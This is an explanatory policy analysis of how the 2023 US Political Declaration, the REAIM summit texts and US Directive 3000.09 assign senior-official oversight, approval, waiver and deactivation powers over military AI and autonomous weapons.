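# Senior-official oversight and deactivation in international declarations on military AI: what states have agreed about who commands

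## The declarations and the kinds of authority they might govern

Since 2023, several dozen governments have endorsed international texts on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). These uses range from payroll software to weapons that select their own targets. The United States drafted one of the texts, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (the 2023 Declaration). Three others came from summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM): the Call to Action of 2023, the Blueprint for Action of 2024 and the Pathways to Action of 2026. None of the four is a treaty. All of them touch on human responsibility for military AI, but only the 2023 Declaration mentions senior officials or deactivating a system.

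### Four texts in three years

The declarations grew out of an older argument about autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and since 2016 in a standing group of experts. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, a clear majority of participating states want a legally binding agreement. The United States opposes one, and because the group decides by consensus, its results have been modest. Meanwhile, the United States and others have promoted "responsible AI", an approach based on shared good practices that have no legal force and leave militaries free to develop the technology within existing law.

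The first REAIM summit met in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised it with South Korea as co-host, and the Government of the Netherlands counted some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. The summit closed with REAIM's Call to Action (2023), a four-page text of 25 numbered points addressed to industry and researchers as well as states.

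On the second day of the same summit, the US State Department released its draft of the 2023 Declaration. Although it appeared alongside the REAIM text, the Declaration is an American initiative and not a REAIM document. The February draft contained twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reprinted in full. No state had endorsed the Declaration by late October 2023, according to the American Society of International Law's note. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 endorsing states. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates the final text to 9 November in its entry *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

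That final text fills two pages. It has an introductory paragraph, ten measures lettered A to J, six undertakings by the endorsing states, and a closing paragraph on what AI and autonomy mean. The drafters removed one of the draft's practices, on keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and moved another, on continued discussions, into the undertakings. They also cut a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the measure on personnel and reworded the clauses on senior officials and deactivation. Anyone quoting the Declaration therefore needs to know which version they are using.

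South Korea's foreign and defence ministries held the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. According to the foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), representatives of more than 90 states attended the ministerial meeting. The summit produced REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024), which has 20 numbered points. One point lists the 2023 Declaration among parallel initiatives but does not adopt its measures. Another covers human control over nuclear weapons decisions, a subject the American drafters had dropped.

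Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to *Summit 2026*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the aim was to turn principles that states had already agreed into practical measures. The meeting took place later than planned, and *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that the process lost some momentum because of the delay. The summit produced REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), which has 28 numbered points. The first seven are preamble, and the rest are recommendations on law, national practice, cooperation between states and work with industry. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the document, and RSIS found no sign of whether a fourth summit would follow.

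A non-binding political declaration is a public statement of what governments believe or intend. A state that endorses one takes on no new duty under international law, so failing to honour it may damage the state's credibility but does not by itself break the law. The state's existing duties, such as those under international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict), do not change. Steene and Jenks (2023) make this point about the 2023 Declaration in a commentary of the same title, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Of the two, only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop the Declaration's text. Chris Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war.

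This form appeals to governments partly because it lets them agree on something while rivals stay outside. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke at A Coruña of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries press ahead. Supporters of a treaty see the same flexibility as the defect. An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the draft Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

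### AI, autonomy and the chain of command

The 2023 Declaration defines artificial intelligence as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns and making predictions. The list of examples ended with "taking action" in the February draft and ends with "generating recommendations" in the final text. The final text also states that an AI application may steer a physical system or be entirely digital. The Declaration's term "military AI capabilities" includes both kinds. Steene and Jenks stress that the term extends beyond weapons to software for recruiting, accounting and intelligence work. The three REAIM texts do not define AI.

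The Declaration defines autonomy as a spectrum involving a system that operates without further human intervention after activation. A missile that homes in on a ship its operator has chosen is low on that spectrum, while a drone that searches an area for hours and chooses what to attack is much higher. Somebody still activates the system under this definition, but the definition does not specify who that is or how much the person must know about what will follow. Specialists also have not agreed on the point at which a weapon counts as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is pushing to put AI into weapons.

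A chain of command is the line of superiors and subordinates through which military orders pass. Commanders are responsible for the orders they give and, within limits, for what their subordinates do. In the United States, the operational chain runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. It continues through their subordinate commanders to the people who operate the weapons and vehicles. A defence ministry also has many powerful people outside this chain. They write policy and buy equipment, and they may outrank most officers in the field without being able to order any of them to attack.

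### Five powers over one drone

For any military AI system, a government has to decide who may approve its development, who may approve its fielding, who may order its use, who supervises that use, and who may switch it off. News reports and official summaries often use the word "oversight" for several of these powers at once. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside piloted fighters, shows how widely these powers can be separated. If the Air Force armed the jet and gave it a mode in which, once activated by a person, it selected and attacked targets with no further human input, the governing American policy would be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09.

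Engineers can do a lot of work on a weapon before any senior official has to approve it. The directive's review procedure excludes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz explained to Breaking Defense (2023), and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft was still at that stage in early 2023. Approval becomes necessary when the programme moves into formal development, when the military commits to engineering a product and not just trying out an idea. For a weapon with the mode supposed here, the work may not go ahead unless three people approve it: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking officer.

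Fielding, which means putting the finished aircraft into service with military units, needs a separate approval. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve again, but the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, whose office handles buying and maintaining equipment, replaces the research chief. A system can pass at the earlier stage and fail here, for instance because tests have shown that it behaves badly outside the conditions its designers had in mind. The 2023 Declaration uses the word "deployment" for this stage, which can mislead because in everyday military speech deploying a force means sending it somewhere. An aircraft approved for fielding may stand in a hangar for years without anyone ordering it into action.

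The order to use the aircraft comes down the chain of command. A combatant commander, acting within instructions from the President and the Secretary of Defense, might authorise armed drones for a campaign; an air commander below would assign them to a mission, and a flight leader would release them. Directive 3000.09 places the same duty on all those who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" such weapons: to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The officials who approved the aircraft for development or fielding are outside this chain. The under secretaries are civilians without operational command, and US law bars the Vice Chairman, despite the rank, from commanding any forces. Both these officials and the commanders answer to the Secretary of Defense and, above the Secretary, to the President.

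Someone has to supervise the aircraft in flight. In this programme, that might be the pilot of the accompanying fighter or a controller on the ground, using a display that shows what the aircraft is doing. This supervision requires a working link and a person with enough time and attention to follow events. If an enemy jams the link, supervision lapses, but the order to carry out the mission may still stand. Senior officials also supervise more slowly and from a distance. Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Policy provides "policy oversight" for the development and employment of autonomous weapons. This official may study how units use the aircraft and issue new guidance, but need not see any particular flight or have the power to veto it.

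NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, reports on a revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes present practice as one "in which a human initiates actions" and envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In such a system, a commander would still order the mission as a whole, but the human role in each attack would shrink from ordering it to supervising it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that commanders remain in charge of every decision and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That assurance is about present systems and does not settle who would hold which power if the future ones arrive.

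Switching off an autonomous weapon depends partly on its design. Under Directive 3000.09, the controls must give trained operators clear procedures "to activate and deactivate system functions", so the pilot or ground controller normally has the switch within reach. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off by itself or obtain further input from an operator. But the ability to stop a system differs from the authority to stop it. A controller with the switch may have orders to let the mission run, while a general entitled to end the mission may be able to do so only by telephoning the controller. Grounding the whole fleet after a malfunction is a larger decision, which would presumably fall to a senior commander or the head of the service rather than the operator.

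An official who holds one of these powers therefore does not necessarily hold the others. The three officials who approve fielding can keep the aircraft out of service, but they cannot send it on a mission or control it once they have approved it. The controller can end a flight without having had a say in whether the Air Force should own the aircraft. Other states will divide these powers differently, and a small military may well leave both approvals to a single procurement office.

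Even in the United States, the holders of authority change. In the summer of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a new manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, covered the change under a headline about "new oversight". In the autumn Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A programme manager is different from a military command, and reforming either could leave the other's powers unchanged.

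An international text could address only some of the five powers. It could also name a power without naming its holder, or name officials but give them a weaker role than approving or forbidding. Which of these powers do the four texts assign, and to whom?

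## The senior-official clause of the 2023 Declaration, word by word

In Paragraph C of the 2023 Declaration, the endorsing states accepted a role for senior officials in overseeing the development and deployment of military AI systems. Oversight is a weaker role than approval. The paragraph is a single sentence of 29 words, and the wording differed slightly in the American draft of February 2023.

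| Element | Draft, February 2023 | Final text, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | "States should ensure" | "States should ensure" |
| Who acts | "senior officials" | "senior officials" |
| What they do | "oversee" | "effectively and appropriately oversee" |
| Stages | "the development and deployment" | "the development and deployment" |
| Scope | "all military AI capabilities with high-consequence applications" | "military AI capabilities with high-consequence applications" |
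| Weapons | "including, but not limited to, weapon systems" | "including, but not limited to, such weapon systems" |

The draft wording comes from the reprint in Inside Unmanned Systems, a trade magazine. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* cites an archived copy of the State Department's own page.

### The state's duty and the officials who carry it out

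The duty in Paragraph C falls on the state. "Should" makes it a recommendation, in keeping with a non-binding text, but "ensure" sets a fairly high standard because it concerns results. A state that orders its officials to supervise a project and then lets them ignore the order has not followed Paragraph C. Paragraph D, by contrast, recommends that states "take proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias, so a state that tries and fails has still followed it. Each government chooses how to meet the Paragraph C standard, and could pass a law, set up a committee or rely on custom.

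The Declaration does not define "senior officials". The drafters wrote "personnel" when they meant operators, engineers and commanders, so "officials" presumably means people higher in the hierarchy. A defence minister, a chief of naval staff or the head of a procurement agency would qualify. Seniority is also relative, since a colonel is a mid-level figure in the Pentagon but may be one of the most powerful people in a small army.

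The Declaration also does not require the officials to be civilians. The United States, which drafted it, does not reserve this work for civilians in its own review procedure. Directive 3000.09 includes a military officer, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, alongside civilian under secretaries. In a country where generals run the defence ministry, generals could supervise the army's AI projects and the state would still comply with the text. The officials do not need to be independent of the project either, so the person under pressure to deliver a drone on schedule could also oversee its development.

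### Overseeing and approving

Steene and Jenks argue in their commentary that a minister's formal responsibility for everything in a defence ministry does not count as overseeing military AI. If it did, every state would have complied with Paragraph C before endorsing it. They write that senior officials must "go beyond general oversight of the defense establishment" and oversee the development and deployment of military AI "more specifically and particularly". Somebody senior therefore has to know about the AI projects themselves. They give the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as examples.

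Their view matters because Steene helped to develop the text and the commentary appeared less than two weeks after the first endorsements. But both men work for the US defence establishment, and they said they aimed to promote the Declaration and prompt discussion. Other governments that endorsed the Declaration did not endorse the commentary. The American reviews are also only examples, so even by Steene and Jenks's account, a state could oversee its projects without giving anyone the power to approve them.

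The Declaration's wording elsewhere also suggests that the clause does not give senior officials a veto. Paragraph G covers personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI, but the drafters chose "oversee" rather than "approve" for senior officials. The best argument for a veto rests on the word "effectively", since a supervisor whom everyone can ignore does not seem effective.

"Effectively" in paragraph C can reasonably be read to require that senior officials be informed and heard, but it is a stretch to read it as giving them a veto. Suppose a deputy minister receives monthly reports on software that recommends targets for artillery. She decides that the tests were too easy and objects in writing, but the army fields the software anyway. A critic could say that her oversight was ineffective because it changed nothing. The government could answer that she found the problem and reported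 it to the chief of staff, who had the authority to accept the risk and did so. Paragraph C does not rule out that answer. The critic would have a stronger case if the army had hidden the test results from her, or if nobody with authority had read her objection.

"Appropriately" is harder to define. Some form of the word "appropriate" occurs in six of the ten measures. In the measures on testing and safeguards, Steene and Jenks take it to mean that graver possible failures call for stricter precautions. They do not apply this idea to Paragraph C, but it would fit there. Officials would then give closer supervision to a missile that chooses its own targets than to a program that summarises intelligence reports. The word also lets governments defend light supervision as appropriate to their size, their constitution or the threats they face, and no outside body decides whether they are right.

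### Development and deployment, but not use

Steene and Jenks write that Paragraph C covers development and deployment "but not use". They point to Paragraphs B, E and G for the responsible use of military AI, and none of these mentions senior officials. On this reading, "deployment" means fielding a system, and orders to use it would pass down the chain of command without any special role for senior officials.

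"Deployment" could also have its everyday military meaning of sending forces somewhere, in which case senior officials would also have to oversee the sending of AI systems on operations. The Declaration has no definition that excludes this reading. Paragraph J mentions "deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour and may need to be switched off, which suggests machines that are running rather than in storage.

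The rest of the text makes it hard to accept the whole objection. The introduction and Paragraphs A and E list "development, deployment, and use" as separate items. If deployment already included every use of a system in operations, "use" would add little to those lists. Paragraph C leaves "use" out of the same list, as the February draft did. Paragraph J also fits the American reading, because a fielded system can behave in unintended ways once someone turns it on.

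A weaker version of the objection still holds. A state could count moving a squadron of armed drones to a war zone as deployment, and ordering one of them to attack as use. Senior officials would then oversee the decision to send the drones but not the decision to strike. The wording allows this reading, although the commentary by someone who worked on the text counts against it. A government can choose to have its senior officials supervise attacks, but endorsing Paragraph C does not mean it has accepted that practice.

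The Washington Times (2023) blurred the distinction on the day the draft came out, reporting that the declaration called on nations to "make sure senior officials remain in charge of the use of AI weapons". The draft clause did not mention use, and overseeing a project is different from being in charge of it.

Deployment and use are harder to separate for software than for aircraft. A planning tool may go into use the moment a technician installs it on a headquarters network. Developers may then update it every few weeks, and some systems keep learning from new data without any formal update. Paragraph I recommends monitoring the safety of such systems, but neither it nor the senior-official clause settles whether a major update counts as a new deployment that senior officials should review. The introduction refers to measures "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle", which supports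 continued attention but lets each state decide which stages are relevant.

When a state buys military AI abroad, its officials can oversee the fielding of the weapon, but the development took place in another country, under another government's officials. The last practice in the February draft recommended that endorsing states discuss how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI. The final text does not mention exports, so Paragraph C does not assure a buyer that it will learn what the seller's officials found.

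### High-consequence applications and "such weapon systems"

Paragraph C applies only to military AI "with high-consequence applications", a term the Declaration does not define. The word "applications" matters because the same software can do different jobs. An image-recognition program might count trucks in a depot or pick out trucks for an air strike, and presumably only the second job would need senior oversight. The system does not have to be a weapon, since a program that warns of incoming missiles could have graver consequences than many guns.

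Beyond clear cases like these, governments must judge for themselves which applications are "high-consequence". They may consider the danger to civilians, the danger to their own troops or the risk of starting a war, and they may judge by the worst possible outcome or the most likely one. The ministry that wants a system will often be the one that classifies it, and if it classes the system as low-consequence, Paragraph C does not apply. The term "high-consequence" therefore gives states more control over the clause's reach than any other phrase in it.

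According to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), the February draft's practice on nuclear weapons was dropped because many signatories felt that agreeing to constrain the weapons would legitimise them. Paragraph C should still apply to AI in nuclear command systems, since a nuclear-armed state could hardly describe it as low-consequence. But the paragraph would have senior officials oversee how such a system is built and fielded, whereas the dropped practice concerned human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

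The sentence ends by including "such weapon systems" among high-consequence applications, but the Declaration has not mentioned any weapon systems up to that point. The word "such" appears in the Japanese foreign ministry's copy, AGORA's copy and the text in Steene and Jenks's commentary, so it is not a copying error on a single website. Steene and Jenks do not explain it.

"Such" may refer to the phrase just before it. The clause would then cover only weapon systems with high-consequence applications, and a state could decide that some of its AI-equipped weapons have none. A rifle sight that uses AI to steady a soldier's aim might fall outside the clause. Alternatively, "such" may mean weapon systems that contain military AI. Paragraph E uses the phrase "weapon systems incorporating such capabilities", and the drafters may have meant to write something similar in Paragraph C. In that case,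 every AI-equipped weapon would count as high-consequence, including the rifle sight.

The narrower meaning is slightly more natural grammatically, because "high-consequence applications" is the nearest phrase that "such" could refer to. It also fits American practice. The reviews that Steene and Jenks cite apply to autonomous weapons "with specified exceptions", so the United States does not send every weapon containing AI to its most senior officials. If the Declaration covered all weapons containing AI, the United States would need to show that those outside the reviews had some other senior oversight. Neither argument is conclusive, and a state that prefers the broader meaning can adopt it.

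### Did the redrafting weaken the clause?

The draft had senior officials oversee "all" high-consequence military AI. Dropping "all" from the final text has little practical effect, because the text still refers to high-consequence capabilities in general, without exceptions, and under either version the state decides which capabilities qualify. A government could now more easily argue that officials may supervise a few sample projects, or set a general policy and leave the individual systems to others, but it would still have to show that such oversight was effective.

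Under the draft, an official who signed the minutes of a quarterly meeting could claim to be overseeing a project. "Effectively" makes that claim harder to defend, while "appropriately" gives the state more discretion. In Paragraph B, the draft had states take "effective steps", such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI lawful, and the drafters changed this to "appropriate steps" in the final text. In Paragraph C, by contrast, they added "effectively" and placed it before "appropriately".

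The addition of "such" may matter more than either change. The draft plainly included AI weapon systems among the things senior officials should oversee, but under the final text a government can argue that only some of those systems are included.

Depp attributes most of the changes between the two versions to haggling over individual words as the United States sought other countries' agreement. He considers the changes improvements or "exceedingly minor", except for the loss of the nuclear practice. He does not discuss the senior-official clause, and neither he nor Steene and Jenks identify who wanted it changed. But the redrafting as a whole helped win support. No other country had publicly signed the draft, while more than 50 had joined the final version by March 2024, when Depp wrote.

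The February wording was already too weak for people who wanted firm limits. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) appeared on the day the draft was released, when the clause still included "all". Restoring that word would do little for such critics if the text remained non-binding. On balance, the redrafting made the clause somewhat weaker for weapons and somewhat stronger against oversight that exists only on paper. The redrafting is hard to credit with making the clause workable, since the draft already let each state limit the work by deciding what counted as high-consequence.

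### "Senior-level review" in the official summary

Many people will know Paragraph C only from the State Department's summary of the Declaration, which Steene and Jenks quote. According to the summary, the guidelines include ensuring that "high-consequence applications undergo senior-level review". This phrase predates the final text, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, used it in its report on the February draft. Both the draft and final clauses use the verb "oversee", so the summary does not match the wording of either.

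Paragraph C does not require a review of each application or a decision at the end, though the summary's phrase "senior-level reviews" may suggest both. If an application undergoes a review, there should be a date on which someone senior examined it, and probably a record of the result. Most readers will also assume that the project could have failed. Steene and Jenks use the same phrase for the American procedure in which officials can refuse permission. American officials who read the summary may well think of that procedure, as may foreign officials who have studied it.

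The summary is weaker than the clause in another respect, because a review can be finished in an afternoon, while overseeing a project suggests attention for as long as it lasts. A state that held one meeting before fielding a system, but involved no senior officials during its development, would fit the summary but fall short of Paragraph C.

Both versions appear in a Pentagon news article, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), which first describes the guidelines with the phrase "senior-level review" and then reprints all ten measures, including the one in which senior officials "oversee". AGORA's summary describes the Declaration as a document that "mandates oversight", which is too strong for a non-binding text, and leaves out the senior officials. In any dispute about what a state has accepted, the Declaration's own wording should count.

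### Filling in the clause

Paragraph C sets no consequence for a failure of oversight. It does not require a state that fields a targeting system without any senior supervision to withdraw the system, investigate the lapse or discipline anyone. If officials supervised the system but missed a serious fault, the paragraph does not make them answerable for the harm, though national law might do so independently of the Declaration.

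The endorsing states set up a process that could have made the clause more specific. In March 2024, representatives of 46 of them met outside Washington for two days with 14 observer countries, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). They formed three working groups on how to carry out the Declaration. The United States and Bahrain led the group on technical matters such as testing, Canada and Portugal led the one on training and accountability, and Austria led the one on "oversight", which covered legal reviews, unintended bias and the role of senior officials.

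The clause closest to the Pentagon's review procedure thus went to a neutral country that in 2018 had joined Brazil and Chile in proposing negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official at the meeting, told Breaking Defense that the work did not mean imposing American standards on countries with different institutions. That was a sensible position for a government seeking endorsements, but it also meant that the American reviews would not automatically define what "oversee" requires.

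In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, Austria still described itself as co-chair of the oversight group, with Germany as its partner. By early 2026, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* referred to the capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration and to an American withdrawal from leadership in the field. It suggested that the REAIM process might take over some of that work. Until it does, a government has to use its own rules or borrow another country's to decide which official should oversee which system, and with what powers.

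## National procedures that give senior oversight its content

Steene and Jenks cite the American senior reviews as an example of the oversight that Paragraph C recommends. The officials who conduct these reviews can forbid a weapon, which is more than the paragraph requires. However, the reviews apply only to certain autonomous weapons, while Paragraph C covers any military AI with high-consequence applications. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive that requires the reviews, and it is not publicly known whether the officials will keep their power to forbid weapons.

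### Which weapons need senior review

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself, even if an operator can override it or choose every target in another mode. Autonomous weapons need senior approval unless the directive exempts them.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval. They attack only what an operator has selected, which may be a single target or a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of tanks. A whole class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model, is too broad to count. A drone that searches an area for any enemy radar and attacks what it finds would be autonomous. Tan notes that Israel's Harpy drone could already do this in the early 1990s.

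The boundary can be hard to apply in combat. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance has found it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is doubtful that an operator selected those targets. An army buying such a swarm would have to settle in advance whether an operator selects the targets, since that determines whether senior officials must approve the purchase.

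The military's intentions also affect how it classifies a weapon. The American company Anduril makes Altius drones that can recognise targets, track them and coordinate as a swarm. But according to Tan, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If the military intends to use a drone only with an operator making that decision, and the drone has no mode meant for autonomous attack, the directive exempts it from senior review.

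Commanders in the field cannot undo that choice on their own. The directive requires combatant commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions unless they have specific approval. Without that approval, a unit could not load software that lets a semi-autonomous drone choose its own targets. The senior review therefore limits how weapons are used as well as which ones are fielded, even though the reviewing officials never order an attack.

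The directive also exempts some weapons that are autonomous:

- weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, under the same two conditions;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

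A ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles could be exempt from senior approval. It would need that approval if it selected people as targets or if its operators could not stop it. Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary procurement process, which has its own approvals.

The directive does not specify who decides that a weapon is exempt. The heads of the military departments and defence agencies submit weapons for review, so the first judgement is presumably theirs. Procurement rules must require a written record of each exemption, which officials should make before formal development and again before fielding. A service that is unsure can ask a working group for advice, but it does not have to. An organisation eager to field a weapon may therefore be the one that decides whether senior officials need to review it.

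Many military AI systems fall outside the directive, which does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters might not need senior review, although a fault in it could kill more people than a fault in one drone. The Pentagon is expanding such software. NDTV quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, on plans for a network of AI agents that would give commanders information faster but leave targeting decisions to people. Tan finds it unclear where AI that plans and recommends military action fits in the directive's categories.

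The senior reviews therefore give no guidance on how officials should oversee such software when a government considers it high-consequence.

### From plans to proof

The under secretaries for policy and research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs carry out the first review before formal development. The largest programmes enter formal development at Milestone B, a fixed point in the procurement process. Others enter it after engineers have completed a preliminary design review and reduced the main technical risks.

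At this point the officials are mostly judging designs and plans. The Department of Defense's directive requires them to verify that the design will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon is designed to keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Developers must have a plan for realistic testing, including against an enemy who tries to defeat the weapon, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary legal review.

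Before fielding, the acquisition chief takes the research chief's place, and the officials need evidence that these plans have worked. The service must have demonstrated that the equipment, training and tactics allow proper human judgement. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A system must also be in place to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that might cause failures. The lawyers complete a full review.

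A prototype weapon still needs the fielding review if the military puts it into operational use. A weapon that the department both develops and fields needs both the development and the fielding approvals. The wording implies that a weapon bought ready-made would need only the fielding approvals.

| Office | Stage | Power to refuse | Role in a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the military department or agency proposing the weapon | Submits it before formal development and before fielding | Can decline to support the weapon | None |
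| Under Secretary for Policy | Both reviews | Yes | May request one |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Before formal development | Yes | May request one |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Before fielding | Yes | May request one |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Both reviews | Yes | May request one |
| Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group | Supports both reviews | No | None |
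| Deputy Secretary of Defense | When an official requests a waiver | Can reject the waiver, so the review goes ahead | Decides |

All three officials at a given stage must approve the weapon, so any one of them can block it. The directive provides no appeal. For a weapon without approval, its flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." However, the Secretary of Defense outranks all three and could presumably overrule a refusal or change the policy.

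These officials are not independent inspectors. The research chief helps to set the department's research priorities for autonomy and also decides whether particular weapons may enter development. The acquisition chief runs the office that oversees buying. Both bring expertise to the review, but both also have an interest in delivering new weapons. The General Counsel's office takes part in the legal review, and the department's test director sets standards for the trials, but neither has a vote in the final decision.

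The working group does much of the preparatory work. The policy chief appoints its chair, and its members represent the procurement, research, testing, legal and AI offices as well as several parts of the Joint Staff. All members must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces, so a manufacturer's representative cannot sit on the group. The group helps the senior officials consider the whole department's interests and advises the services on problems that a review might raise, but its support does not guarantee that a weapon will be approved.

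Officials can approve a weapon that they believe still carries some risk. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it sets no numerical limit. Two officials could therefore agree on what a test showed but disagree on whether the remaining danger was acceptable, in which case the more cautious official would prevail under the directive.

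Approval also does not cover every later version of a weapon. Paragraph C leaves open whether a major software update requires new oversight. Directive 3000.09 requires another review if changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take the weapon substantially beyond what the officials approved. Fixing a navigation fault might not require a new review, but an update that let a ship-hunting drone attack trucks probably would. A long series of small updates is harder to judge, because each may be minor even though together they produce a very different weapon.

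### Waivers for urgent military need

Any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews in a case of "urgent military need". If the Deputy Secretary agrees, the weapon can go ahead without the approvals it would normally need. A combatant commander who wants a weapon quickly would have to persuade one of the four officials to make the request.

The Department of Defense's directive does not define urgent military need. It sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require officials to review the weapon after the emergency, although other laws or policies may. A waiver covers both the approvals and the standards that the officials would have checked. The separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, as does the duty of commanders and operators to follow the law of war.

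A waiver replaces the judgement of three officials with that of a single, more senior one. Suppose large numbers of enemy drones attacked American forces, and a commander wanted to send autonomous aircraft to attack the launch crews. The aircraft would not be exempt, because their targets would include people. The policy chief might request a waiver and the Deputy Secretary might grant it the same day. A senior official would have examined the case, but perhaps only briefly and with incomplete test results.

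Paragraph C would not clearly forbid this. It has no exception for emergencies, but a government could argue from the word "appropriately" that faster oversight suits an emergency. That argument would weaken if the weapon stayed in service for years without a senior official looking at it again.

### What is known about actual reviews

The directive is public, but the Pentagon says little about how it is applied. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about the reviews and which weapons have gone through them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often officials have refused a weapon or how often the Deputy Secretary has granted a waiver. Without figures, they also cannot tell whether an unused veto would mean that the services submit only sound projects or that the reviewers are lenient.

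Tan reads the directive as implying that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and knows of no reports that it does. The directive is weak evidence of this, because it allows such weapons once the officials have approved them. Tan also finds no direct Pentagon denial, though the department came close when it assured Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That assurance does not show whether any reviews have taken place, and officials may have approved weapons for development that are not yet in service. Tan says Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon.

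### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It ordered the Secretary of Defense, whom it calls the Secretary of War, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. It also ordered an annual review of the directive to keep up with changes in AI.

Searches of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no revised directive, and Vincent's report of 2 December on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new text without publicity, as it did when it revised its targeting doctrine in April, according to NDTV. The only public edition of that doctrine is from 2018. It is therefore unknown whether the senior approvals are still required.

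The memorandum does not settle the matter, because it mentions neither the senior reviews nor the officials who conduct them. Much of it favours speed. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A Pentagon official who considered the reviews too slow could cite these passages to argue for fewer signatures, more exemptions or easier waivers.

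Other passages in the memorandum would support keeping the reviews. The White House wants the updated directive to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and it promises rigorous oversight. It also holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable for keeping AI use within constitutional and privacy protections. An official who wanted to keep the vetoes could argue that approval by the department's leaders serves these aims well. But the memorandum leaves the choice to the Secretary of Defense, who could also achieve them by giving commanders more responsibility and the under secretaries less.

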